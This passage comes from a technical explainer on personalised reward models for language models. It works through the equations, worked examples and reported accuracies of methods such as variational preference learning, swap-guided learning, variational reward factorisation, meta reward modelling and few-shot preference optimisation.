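During training, the encoder receives some of a person's pairs, and the model predicts her choice on another pair. Poddar and colleagues repeated each of these other pairs four or eight times, with a different selection of her remaining pairs each time, and found this essential with larger datasets. This training requires knowing which pairs came from the same person, and Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, point out that anonymised data often lack this information. They also object that VPL needs a fixed number of answers from each newcomer.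 That objection seems to apply only to the simpler encoder used in control tasks, since the attention layer in one of the language tests received anywhere from two to eight pairs.

### The evidence lower bound

Ordinary maximum likelihood would average the probability of each choice over every possible z, an integral that is too hard to compute for a neural network. VPL instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed the log of that average, the evidence lower bound. If $C_u$ stands for the pairs given to the encoder, $q(z \mid C_u)$ for the distribution it outputs and p(z) for a prior shared by everyone, the bound for one further choice is

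$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, z) - r(x, y_l, z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is the log-likelihood of the person's choice, averaged over draws of z from her distribution. It rises when z carries information that helps to predict her. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far her distribution lies from the prior. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the term equals

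$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

A number in z with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to this penalty, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82. The penalty is a form of shrinkage because it pulls everyone towards the same description unless their choices justify a different one.

In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a factor β. When β is below 1, the expression is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

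### Serving a new person

After a new user labels a few pairs, the encoder computes her z in one pass, without further training. To use z, the system needs a policy (the part that chooses actions or writes answers) that also takes z as an input. Poddar and colleagues trained such a policy in their simulated control tasks on values of z drawn from the prior, so that it could later serve any user.

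As mentioned earlier, they trained it on probabilities instead of raw rewards. The formula averages over other options B in the data:

$$\tilde r(A, z) = \operatorname*{average}_{B}\; \sigma\big(r(A, z) - r(B, z)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives three options rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one person and 0, 10 and 20 for another. Replacing each reward with the option's average probability of being preferred over these same three options gives a range of 0.30 to 0.70 for the first person and 0.17 to 0.83 for the second. The second person's range is now 1.6 times as wide as the first's, down from ten times. In a simulated maze, policies trained on these probabilities reached the preferred goal more often than policies trained on raw rewards or on rewards divided by their mean or maximum. The language experiments tested only the reward model, so they don't show whether a language model can write better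 answers from an inferred z.

### The results of 2024

These tests used only simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two users both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs.

| Simulated users | Base model | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only cats against dogs | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
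| UltraFeedback-P, four types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Poddar and colleagues also trained both models on the choices of the honesty user alone. The pooled model reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%, so the encoder did no harm when there were no differences between users to learn. These scores also roughly indicate what a separate model for each type of user could achieve. VPL came close to that level with two types but fell far short with four.

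The two-type test is easier than real personalisation because the two users disagree on every pair, so every answer reveals something about the user's type. The encoder's pairs also came from a fixed list of 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, so an encoder could do well by memorising how each type answers them. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the fixed list as a limitation and hope to use choices from ordinary conversations instead.

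The same feature helps to explain VPL's resistance to noise. When 25% of the labels given to the encoder were flipped at test time, VPL still beat the other models, and more labelled pairs made it more robust. If there are only two types of people and each type's usual answers are known, the majority of eight answers identifies a person's type 93% of the time at this error rate, compared with 75% for two answers. When 50% of the labels were flipped, they carried no information, and VPL did no better than the pooled model. Real people don't fall into two known types, so the same error rate would probably reduce accuracy more.

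In the control tasks, choosing informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance. The system chose the set of questions whose answers would reveal the most about z. It chose them once, after training, so every new user got the same questions. Poddar and colleagues did not try this with language models.

### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail by producing the same z for everyone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this with newer base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The means drifted to 0 and the standard deviations to 1, which brings the KL penalty to zero, and the reward model predicted without using z. This is posterior collapse, a familiar problem with variational models, and it turns VPL back into a pooled model. Kalra and colleagues also observed it in simulated control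 tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions.

Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the reward model ignores z. First, choices are noisy and texts are complicated, so z is unstable early in training and the reward model learns to predict choices without using it. Second, the reward model receives the full prompt and response, from which a strong model can predict many choices without information about who made them.

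A large KL penalty can make collapse the best solution even for a perfect optimiser. Suppose there are two equally common types of user. Knowing a user's type raises the probability the model gives to her actual preference from 50% to 75%, and users do choose that way 75% of the time. The average log-likelihood then rises by 0.13 per choice, but a z that fully separates the two types has a KL penalty of at least log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, the model does better if it gives everyone the same z. Full separation improves the objective only when β is below about 0.19.

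But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and Kim used values of β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. On UltraFeedback-P with two types, the 3B model collapsed at the smallest value but not at one ten times larger. It seems more likely that the encoder failed to find a useful signal, and then even a tiny penalty was enough to cause collapse.

To diagnose collapse, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's pairs, creating an imaginary user with the opposite choices. If the encoder gives both users the same distribution, z contains no information about their preferences. On Pets, the encoder did this with the 8B model. With the 3B model, the swap reversed the signs of the means and left the variances roughly unchanged. Similarly, if we reverse every choice used to fit a linear reward model, the fitted weights change sign and their standard errors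 stay the same.

### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim turned this pattern into a training method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). It changes VPL in three places.

A guidance loss trains the encoder to produce mirrored distributions for the real and the imaginary user. With ℓ for the logarithm of the variances, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

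The cosine is −1 when two vectors point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way, so the loss is zero for a perfect mirror image. The factor η, set to 0.1, gives the variances less weight than the means.

A normal distribution may be too simple a shape for z, so SPL also passes each draw through an inverse autoregressive flow. This is a series of steps that shift and rescale every number in z, by amounts that depend on the numbers before it in the list. The encoder supplies an extra vector c to control the flow, and SPL splits it into a part that changes sign under the swap and a part that doesn't:

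$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c_{\text{swap}})$$

Only $c_d$ controls the shifts and only $c_s$ controls the scales, which helps preserve the mirror pattern. On four-type UltraFeedback-P, this split raised accuracy by about 2 points over an ordinary flow.

The last change is to the reward model. VPL attaches z to the response's embedding, whereas SPL uses z to compute a multiplier and an offset for every number in the embedding. Kim and Kim intend this to give z more influence when it carries a clear signal. But the multiplier and offset depend on a single draw of z, not on its estimated variance, so the model would have to learn to recognise an unclear z.

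Active units, the table's measure of collapse, is the share of numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. Accuracies are averages over three runs at β = 0.000003, and all users were simulated.

| Data and base model | Pooled accuracy | VPL accuracy | SPL accuracy | Active units, VPL | Active units, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% | not given | not given |
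| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% | not given | not given |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

These accuracies aren't comparable with those from 2024. The pooled model now does better than chance on the two-type data, so this version evidently includes pairs the users agree on.

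SPL avoided collapse in every setting, but it beat the pooled model by only about 1 point with two types and by 4.5 to 5 points with four. With two types, VPL's z varied and about 90% of its units were active, yet VPL predicted choices no better than the pooled model. Counting active units can therefore detect collapse, but it can't show that z describes a person's taste.

Kim and Kim also removed parts of SPL to see which ones matter. On the four-type data with the 8B model, the guidance loss alone left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units. One reason may be that a cosine depends almost entirely on direction, so tiny mirrored means satisfy the loss as well as large ones. The flow alone reached 59.1%. Adding either the guidance loss or the new use of z in the reward model to the flow raised accuracy to 62.1%, and all three parts together reached 62.2%. The guidance loss mattered more with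 the smaller model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

With a quarter of the choices flipped, SPL still reached 61.4% on the 3B model. It was much weaker with only two to four labelled pairs per user, scoring 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for the pooled model.

The imaginary opposite user is realistic in Pets, where the encoder's pairs compare only cats and dogs, so the opposite of a cat lover is a dog lover. It is less realistic elsewhere, since few people prefer false answers to truthful ones, for example. SPL therefore shapes z partly around users who are rare in practice. This did no visible harm in the simulations, but Kim and Kim didn't test the method on real people's choices.

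### A prior learned from other users

Federated learning trains a shared model while each person's data stay on her device. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse is especially likely here because each device has few pairs and often only one kind of preference. The KL penalty then outweighs the small gain in likelihood from using z.

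The method replaces the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of the distributions inferred for other users. Each device learns its own weights, so a person's estimate shrinks towards those of similar people. Another loss pulls every z towards one of a few prototypes and keeps the prototypes at right angles. Each device shares the mean and variance of its user's z, but not the labelled pairs.

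Koo and colleagues tested this on simulated users, which they created by dividing a public dataset of human choices. Half the users got only pairs about helpfulness, and the other half got only pairs about harmlessness. The researchers set the number of prototypes to two, one for each group. They used GPT-4o to measure how often the fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's.

For users not included in training, a federated version of VPL won 49% of comparisons on helpfulness and 75% on harmlessness. A pooled federated model won 47% and 79%, and the new method won 63% and 91%. Each evaluation used at most 30 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 9 points, so only the larger differences are informative. A developer who doesn't know how many kinds of user there are would also have to guess the number of prototypes.

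### Giving uncertain users less weight

Variational reward factorisation (VRF), the method of *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combines an encoder like VPL's with a shared basis of reward functions. Its encoder produces a separate normal distribution for each labelled pair i and combines them by precision:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

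If every pair has a standard deviation of 1, the person's standard deviation is 0.5 after four pairs and 0.22 after twenty. Each shared reward function has its own normal distribution, and functions whose distributions are closer to the person's get more weight. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

A large $\sigma_u$ need not spread the weights evenly. The squared distance to function k contains $(\sigma_u - \sigma_k)^2$ for each number in z, and the part that depends only on $\sigma_u$ is the same for all functions, so it cancels. If all the functions have equally wide distributions, the uncertainty $\sigma_u$ has no effect on the person's weights.

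VRF reduces the influence of uncertain users through its training loss instead. Let $g_k$ be the gap between the chosen and the rejected response on function k, and $w_k$ the person's weight on it. The predicted gap is $m = \sum_k w_k g_k$, and its variance is $s^2 = \sum_k w_k (g_k - m)^2$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Suppose someone's weight is split evenly between two functions with gaps of 3 and −1. The predicted gap is 1 with a variance of 4. The variance lowers the probability the model gives her choice from 73% to 65%, and it makes the pair push the predicted gap upwards about a fifth less strongly. If all her weight were on one function, the variance would be zero and the loss would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

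The discount depends on how widely a person's weights are spread and how much the functions disagree about the pair, and only indirectly on how much data she has given. For example, it applies to someone who has shown in a hundred choices that she values two qualities equally, but not to someone with only three choices that all point to one function. Because the discount divides the gap between two responses' scores by a positive number, it never changes which response scores higher. It affects the trained model only by changing what the model learns from each pair.

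Even so, the loss seems to matter. On PRISM, with Qwen3 0.6B as the base model, replacing it with the ordinary loss lowered VRF's accuracy for unseen users from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%.

| Dataset | Who chose | Pooled model | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | Simulated users | 90.5% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 training pairs per seen user | Real trained labelers | 60.4% | 56.7% | 62.4% |
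| PRISM | Real people | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

VRF beat the pooled model by 4.6 points for simulated users but only 1.4 to 2 points for real ones. VPL did worse than the pooled model on all three datasets. Collapse alone can't explain this, since a model that doesn't use z should match the pooled one. Overfitting is a possible cause.

On PRISM, VRF was 1.9 points more accurate than PAL, the next best method, even when each newcomer supplied only one pair. One choice gives very little information about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from better shared reward functions. Once the language model has processed the newcomer's pairs, VRF and VPL compute her description in less than a millisecond, while methods that fit weights by optimisation take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

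### Whether the stated uncertainty is calibrated

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it is right as often as it implies. If the encoder outputs a standard deviation of 0.5 for some number in z, the true value should lie within 0.5 of the mean for about 68% of people. Training these models does not guarantee calibration.

For VPL's experiments on UltraFeedback-P, Poddar and colleagues list β as zero, which removes the KL penalty. The objective is then the average log-likelihood over draws of z, which can't exceed the log-likelihood at the best single z. It is therefore highest when the encoder's standard deviation is zero, however few choices the person has made. The tiny values of β in SPL favor small standard deviations almost as strongly. In the control tasks, β rose repeatedly from 0 to 1 during training, so there is more reason to trust the standard deviations there.

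VRF's standard deviation has a different weakness, which is that it always shrinks as pairs accumulate, whether or not they agree. Two pairs with means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 1 give a combined standard deviation of 0.71, the same as two pairs with identical means would. The encoder processes each pair separately, so it can't widen the distribution when a person contradicts herself. In one example from PRISM, a user with ten pairs and varied tastes had an average standard deviation of 0.56, and another with ten pairs and two clear tastes had 0.36. That difference must come from the individual pairs, because the formula doesn't account for conflict between them.

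The numbers in z have no fixed meaning outside the model, so we can't compare them with a true value, but we can test the predictions made from them. A researcher could average the predicted probability over many draws of z and check whether people choose a response 70% of the time when that average is 70%, separately for people with three pairs and people with thirty. The studies of VPL, SPL and VRF report no such test, on simulated or real users. The VRF study groups unseen users by the model's uncertainty about them and finds that VRF is more accurate than the other methods in every group, but this doesn't show whether the uncertainty is the right size.

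Good predictions wouldn't prove that the standard deviations are right either. An encoder can place an unfamiliar person at a point in z where the reward model gives probabilities close to one half, and still output a standard deviation near zero. That would matter little for ranking two answers, but a system that uses the spread of z to decide when it has asked enough questions would stop too early. Poddar and colleagues also suggest that a model could refuse to answer while its uncertainty about the user is high, but if the standard deviation were too small, the model would answer too soon.

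## Meta-learning a model that adapts from a few examples

VPL's training is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to a new person from little data. Each person in the training data becomes a small task. Developers split each person's pairs into a support set, which the model adapts to, and a query set, which measures how well the adapted model predicts that person's other choices. They change the shared parts of the model to reduce errors on the query set.

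Suppose the woman with twenty pairs once picked a long answer by accident. An ordinary fit improves if the model reproduces that choice. In meta-learning, reproducing a support pair doesn't lower the loss, which falls only if adapting to some of her choices helps the model predict the others.

### The two loops of Meta Reward Modeling

Meta-learning can train the starting point from which a model adapts. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do this for a reward model built from shared reward functions. Unlike LoRe's, a person's weights on these functions can be negative. Everyone's weights start at the same values, $w_0$. In the inner loop, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) adjusts them to one person by gradient descent on her support set:

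$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u^{\text{support}}(w_0)$$

Here L is the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative of the log-likelihood, and α is the step size. The outer loop measures the loss of the adjusted weights on her query set and improves the starting weights:

$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - \beta \nabla_{w_0} \sum_u L_u^{\text{query}}(w_u)$$

The same query losses also update the shared functions. When a newcomer arrives, only the inner loop runs.

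The example of the man with five choices shows what one inner step does. Suppose training has produced a starting weight of 0.5 for both brevity and warmth. Each of his choices moves a weight in proportion to the difference between the two answers on that function, multiplied by the probability the model gave to the answer he rejected.

| His choice | Brevity | Warmth | Probability before | Pull on brevity | Pull on warmth | Probability after |
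|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer, cooler | −2 | −1 | 18% | −1.64 | −0.82 | 35% |
| Longer, warmer | −1 | +1 | 50% | −0.50 | +0.50 | 61% |
| Shorter, much warmer | +1 | +2 | 82% | +0.18 | +0.36 | 75% |
| Longer, equally warm | −1 | 0 | 38% | −0.62 | 0 | 48% |
| Shorter, equally warm | +1 | 0 | 62% | +0.38 | 0 | 52% |

The pulls add up to −2.20 on brevity and +0.05 on warmth, so a step size of 0.2 changes his weights to 0.06 and 0.51. The choice the model predicted worst accounts for most of the change on brevity and cancels nearly all of the upward pull on warmth. An unconstrained fit to the same choices gave weights of −1.2 and 1.6, and shrinkage towards an average of 0.5 gave −0.35 and 0.74. Stopping after one step therefore also acts as shrinkage, and in this case it shrinks the weights more.

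The outer gradient passes through the inner step, which multiplies a small change in $w_0$ by I − αH. Here H is the sum of p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ over the support pairs, the same expression as the Fisher information. The starting value of a weight therefore matters less when the person's choices reveal more about that weight. In the example, raising the starting weight on brevity by 0.1 raises the adapted weight by only 0.07.

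MRM also gives more weight in the outer loop to people whose choices the adapted model predicts badly. Someone with a query loss of $L_u$ gets a weight of

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where τ is the median loss in the current batch of people and γ is 0.5. If two people have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, the median is 0.7 and their weights are 0.60 and 0.40. The harder person counts one and a half times as much.

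A high loss can come from unusual tastes or inconsistent answers. Extra weight may help the shared functions cover unusual tastes, but it only adds noise when the answers are inconsistent. When Cai and colleagues set the threshold so high that only the tenth of people who were hardest to predict got the larger weights, accuracy fell overall and even for the people who were hardest to predict.

### What MRM gains on real choices

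Cai and colleagues tested MRM on real people's choices, with two shared functions and one inner step per person. They put 10% of each person's training pairs in the support set. The table shows accuracies for unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Dataset | Data from each newcomer | Pooled model | LoRe | MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About three conversations | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
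| Reddit TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | 50 pairs | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | 50 pairs | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

MRM beat the pooled model by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues report slightly higher figures for a version that takes its embeddings from a newer reward model, but the other methods didn't have that advantage. Accuracy rose for every method as newcomers supplied more pairs, though LoRe improved noticeably only with the larger numbers of pairs. MRM stayed ahead at every number tested.

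The formatting error that inflated LoRe's published figures doesn't seem to affect these results. The accompanying code, ModalityDance's *One Adapts to Any* (2026), has its own script for preparing PRISM, and its sample code formats chosen and rejected responses identically. No method came close to the 98% accuracy that Eldagla and colleagues obtained with the error present.

When Cai and colleagues trained each person's weights separately, without meta-learning, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the pooled model. Much of the benefit of meta-learning on PRISM therefore came from preventing personalisation from reducing accuracy. Removing the extra weight on hard users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

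It is less clear how much of MRM's lead comes from the personal weights. The method uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. On PRISM the learning rate was 0.001, and whether such a small step changes many predictions depends on the scale of the shared functions. Accuracy rises with more pairs, which suggests that adaptation has some effect, but the ablations don't measure that effect because they don't include the starting weights without adaptation.

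MRM was right 37.9% of the time for the tenth of unseen PRISM users it predicted worst, compared with 36.1% without meta-learning. These users don't necessarily have unusual tastes. If a model had a 65% chance of being right on every pair, and each user had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would average 37% through bad luck alone.

### Adapting without gradient steps

A network can also predict a person's other choices by taking their support pairs as input. Its weights stay the same for everyone, and training on many people determines how the pairs affect the predictions.

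*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to adapt from a few examples. A separate language model turns each prompt and its response into one embedding. GPO joins this embedding to the response's preference score to form one input, and uses a zero in place of any score the transformer has to predict. The transformer doesn't receive the order of the examples, so shuffling them doesn't change its predictions.

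For a group g with n scored responses, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i,\, x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m})$$

where x stands for the embeddings and y for the scores. The number of examples, m, is random, so the network learns to handle short and long histories.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO mainly on survey answers from 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. It matched the answers of new groups better than the best alternative did, by an average of 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. The answers came from real people, but averaging over a group removes most of the noise in individual answers. Cai and colleagues tested GPO on individual people. It was exactly as accurate as the pooled model for unseen PRISM users and 0.2 to 0.4 points better on Reddit TL;DR.

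A neural process condenses the examples into one vector. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, compute a vector for each pair, average these vectors and pass the result to the reward model:

$$z_u = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_1(y_{w,i},\, y_{l,i})\right), \qquad r_u(y) = g(y, z_u)$$

Here $h_1$, $h_2$ and g are neural networks, and y includes the prompt. The design resembles VPL's, but z is a single estimate without a standard deviation or a KL penalty. In a version for language models, the averaged vector sets multipliers for the model's weights, so the model can write for a new user without further training.

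Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the reward model on two types of simulated user who compare numbers between 0 and 1. Up to 0.5, both types prefer larger numbers. Above 0.5, one type still prefers larger numbers and the other prefers smaller ones. The model's accuracy was 75.2% with no examples, 80.0% with one pair, 88.2% with three, 93.6% with five and 97.2% with ten.

The two types disagree on half of all random pairs, so each pair has an even chance of revealing a user's type. The best possible learner, given both types in advance, would reach 87.5% accuracy after one pair and 96.9% after three. The neural process needed about three times as many examples, even though these users never contradicted themselves.

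### Training on synthetic users and testing on real ones

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, put a person's past choices into the prompt of the language model that writes the answers. Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO) then trains the model on a choice the person made about another question. With s(y) for the DPO score, now computed with the past choices in the prompt, the loss is proportional to

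$$\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

DPO's own loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. This loss, known as IPO, aims for a fixed gap instead.

Singh and colleagues knew of no suitable dataset with enough real people, so they created 1,500 synthetic users for general questions, such as what to cook or which podcast to try. They used language models to describe people of different ages, regions and genders, write answers from varied viewpoints and choose between those answers for each user. When a description was too vague to settle a choice, as many were, the language model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would explain the choice. Before this step, a user's choice on a typical pair was about as unpredictable as a 66–34 split. Afterwards it was about as unpredictable as a 97–3 split, which makes the synthetic users far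 more consistent than real people.

FSPO fine-tunes Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the original model, with GPT-4o judging on behalf of the synthetic users.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled training with IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO, one past choice | 65.7% |
| FSPO, four past choices | 72.1% |
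| FSPO, eight past choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO that first writes a description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

FSPO needed more than four past choices to beat a model trained on everyone's choices together.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, evenly split by gender and continent. Each made nine choices for FSPO to adapt to, then compared answers to 11 further questions. They preferred FSPO's answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model trained to imitate the preferred synthetic answers. The researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so those features don't explain the result.

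These wins show that training on synthetic users can produce answers real people like. They are weaker evidence for personalisation, because neither of the other models had pooled preference training. In tests with synthetic users, a model with only that training won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model. To measure what the nine choices contributed, the study would have needed to compare FSPO with a pooled model, or with FSPO given somebody else's choices in the prompt.

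Singh and colleagues also report 82.8% accuracy on PRISM, against 61.7% for pooled training. In tests by Cai and colleagues, personalised methods reached only 61 to 65% for unseen users. Singh and colleagues don't explain how they divided the people and pairs for testing, so their 82.8% is a poor basis for comparison.

### Models that use past choices but not their direction

A model can use past choices in its prompt without considering which response the person chose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models with four past pairs in the prompt, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some of those pairs. They kept a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new labels would make the opposite choice on the test pair. When the models' original prediction was right, the swap changed it only 14% of the time.

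For UltraFeedback-P with two types of user, the past pairs raised accuracy on the training data from about 49% to at least 97%, but accuracy on new pairs was only 52 to 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 7% to 9% with two types of user but lowered it from 21% to 8% with four.

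These models had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may handle the labels better, but FSPO could still have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues matched some questions to users' traits, for example by giving older people questions about retirement, so the questions in a user's history reveal something about her even without her choices. Swapping the labels in FSPO's prompt would show how much it depends on them.

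Wang and colleagues propose to write the choices into temporary weights, a method they call Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT). For each past pair, the reward model computes an internal vector $k_w$ for the chosen response and $k_l$ for the rejected one. It then changes a weight matrix W in several of its layers:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k_w - k_l)^\top$$

The vector v comes from the reward model's final layer and points toward higher reward, and η is the step size. When the model scores a new response with internal vector k, the update adds $\eta\, v\,(k_w - k_l)^\top k$ to the layer's output. This raises the score if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. After the update, the prompt no longer needs to include the past pairs.

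The labels now determine the sign of the update. Wang and colleagues prove, for a model with one such layer, that swapping all the labels exactly reverses the change in the gap between two rewards. In their test, the share of predictions that changed when the labels were swapped rose from 14% to 78%. It need not reach 100%, because the reversed change may be too small to outweigh the prediction from the shared weights.

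P-TTT's update is close to the inner step of MRM. In MRM, a choice changes the weights more when the model gave it a lower probability. P-TTT counts every choice equally, which makes the update faster to compute, but a choice the model already predicted then affects the weights as much as one it gave a low probability.

The ranges below cover two base models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. All users were simulated and supplied four past pairs.

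| Simulated users | Pooled model | Past pairs in the prompt | MRM | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 49.9% | 51.9–53.3% | 69.6–70.7% | 74.5–75.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 58.4–58.5% | 60.1–60.5% | 59.4–62.3% | 64.0–64.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8–50.0% | 51.1–56.0% | 57.4–58.2% | 61.3–62.5% |

With two types of user, VPL and GPO stayed within a point of chance. MRM and P-TTT did much better, probably because the direction of each choice is built into their updates, whereas VPL and GPO have to learn from data what the labels mean. P-TTT also scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model given the past pairs in its prompt.

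Wang and colleagues did not test P-TTT on real people's choices, such as those in PRISM. Their simulated users never contradict themselves, so the test doesn't show how one careless answer would affect the temporary weights. It also provides little evidence about new users, because the UltraFeedback-P user types were the same in training and testing, and only half of the PersonalLLM test pairs came from new users.

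### Too few training users, or unfamiliar newcomers

Each person is one example of how to adapt, so a meta-learned model can have thousands of preference pairs and still too few people. The number of people it needs depends on what the shared part has to learn. Learning a good starting point takes few people. In our earlier example, people's weights have a variance of 0.09, and estimating a weight from twenty pairs adds another 0.2 to the variance. If we average the estimates for twenty people, each starting weight has a standard error of only 0.12. This fits the results on Reddit TL;DR, where MRM improved on the pooled model after training on 20 people, although its shared functions have thousands of numbers to learn.

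A network that takes past pairs as input has to learn the whole rule for turning choices into predictions. With few training users, it can learn to recognise those users instead. In PRISM, for example, a network could identify a training user by the topics of her prompts and reproduce her tastes without using her choices, but this would not help it predict a newcomer's tastes. Singh and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts by including questions that anyone might ask and giving the synthetic users partly overlapping tastes. In their tests, they varied the amount of data per user but not the number of users. Cutting each user's data to a quarter lowered FSPO's win rate from 82.6% to 69.5%.

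The model also makes larger errors for newcomers who differ more from the training users. In the example with brevity and warmth, one inner step moves the estimate of the man's weight on brevity only about a third of the way from its starting value to the true weight, averaged over the choices he might make. This leaves an error of about 0.3 if his true weight is 0.5 away from the start, and about 1.4 if it is 2 away. More steps would bring the estimate closer to an unusual person's true weights, but they would also fit more of the noise in everyone's choices.

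Singh and colleagues measured a mild version of this problem with synthetic users who wanted reviews of films and books. Given eight past choices, FSPO won 80.4% of comparisons for the kinds of user it had trained on. It won 73.6% for users who combined two familiar traits in a new way, such as wanting reviews that were both negative and concise. Tastes unlike any in training would presumably be harder still.

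Personal weights may not improve predictions for real newcomers, even when they come from the same population as the training users. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared reward model to 140 Community Alignment annotators, then fitted personal weights for 60 others. The population's weights alone predicted the newcomers' choices 2.9 points better than the underlying reward model. Adding personal weights fitted to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and using 10, 25 or 50 pairs never raised it above what the population's weights achieved. They didn't use meta-learning, so a starting point and step size trained for adaptation might have avoided the loss at five pairs. But a better starting point can't make personal weights useful if 50 of a person's choices contain no usable signal beyond the population's taste.

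## Written user profiles in place of numerical ones

A language model can also read a person's few choices, write a description of what she seems to want, and judge new answers by that description. Suppose the woman with twenty pairs had asked a yes-or-no question each of the six times she picked the shorter answer. A reward model with one weight for length would fit a mild preference for long answers. A language model that reads her prompts could propose that she likes explanations but dislikes padding, and apply that idea to new questions. It doesn't need other users' choices to do this, because its training text already contains a lot about what people like.

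This general knowledge acts as the prior. Suppose each of her choices has a 75% chance of fitting a certain profile if the profile is true, and a 50% chance if it is irrelevant. If fifteen of her twenty choices fit, the odds that the profile is true are multiplied by 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 14. A profile that was 25% likely beforehand is now 82% likely, while one that was 1% likely reaches only 12%. Language models don't do this calculation explicitly, but any learner with a prior needs more evidence to infer a rare taste than a common one.

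Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, measured what such knowledge adds for real people, who each made twenty choices between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. A language model read pairs of options, but not anyone's choices, and named ten dimensions that might matter, such as emotional depth. The researchers found the direction in a 4,096-number embedding that best matched each dimension, then fitted ten weights per person. The fitted weights predicted held-out choices better than weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. A purely statistical method, which picks the ten directions along which the options vary most, did about as well on films but worse on dilemmas.

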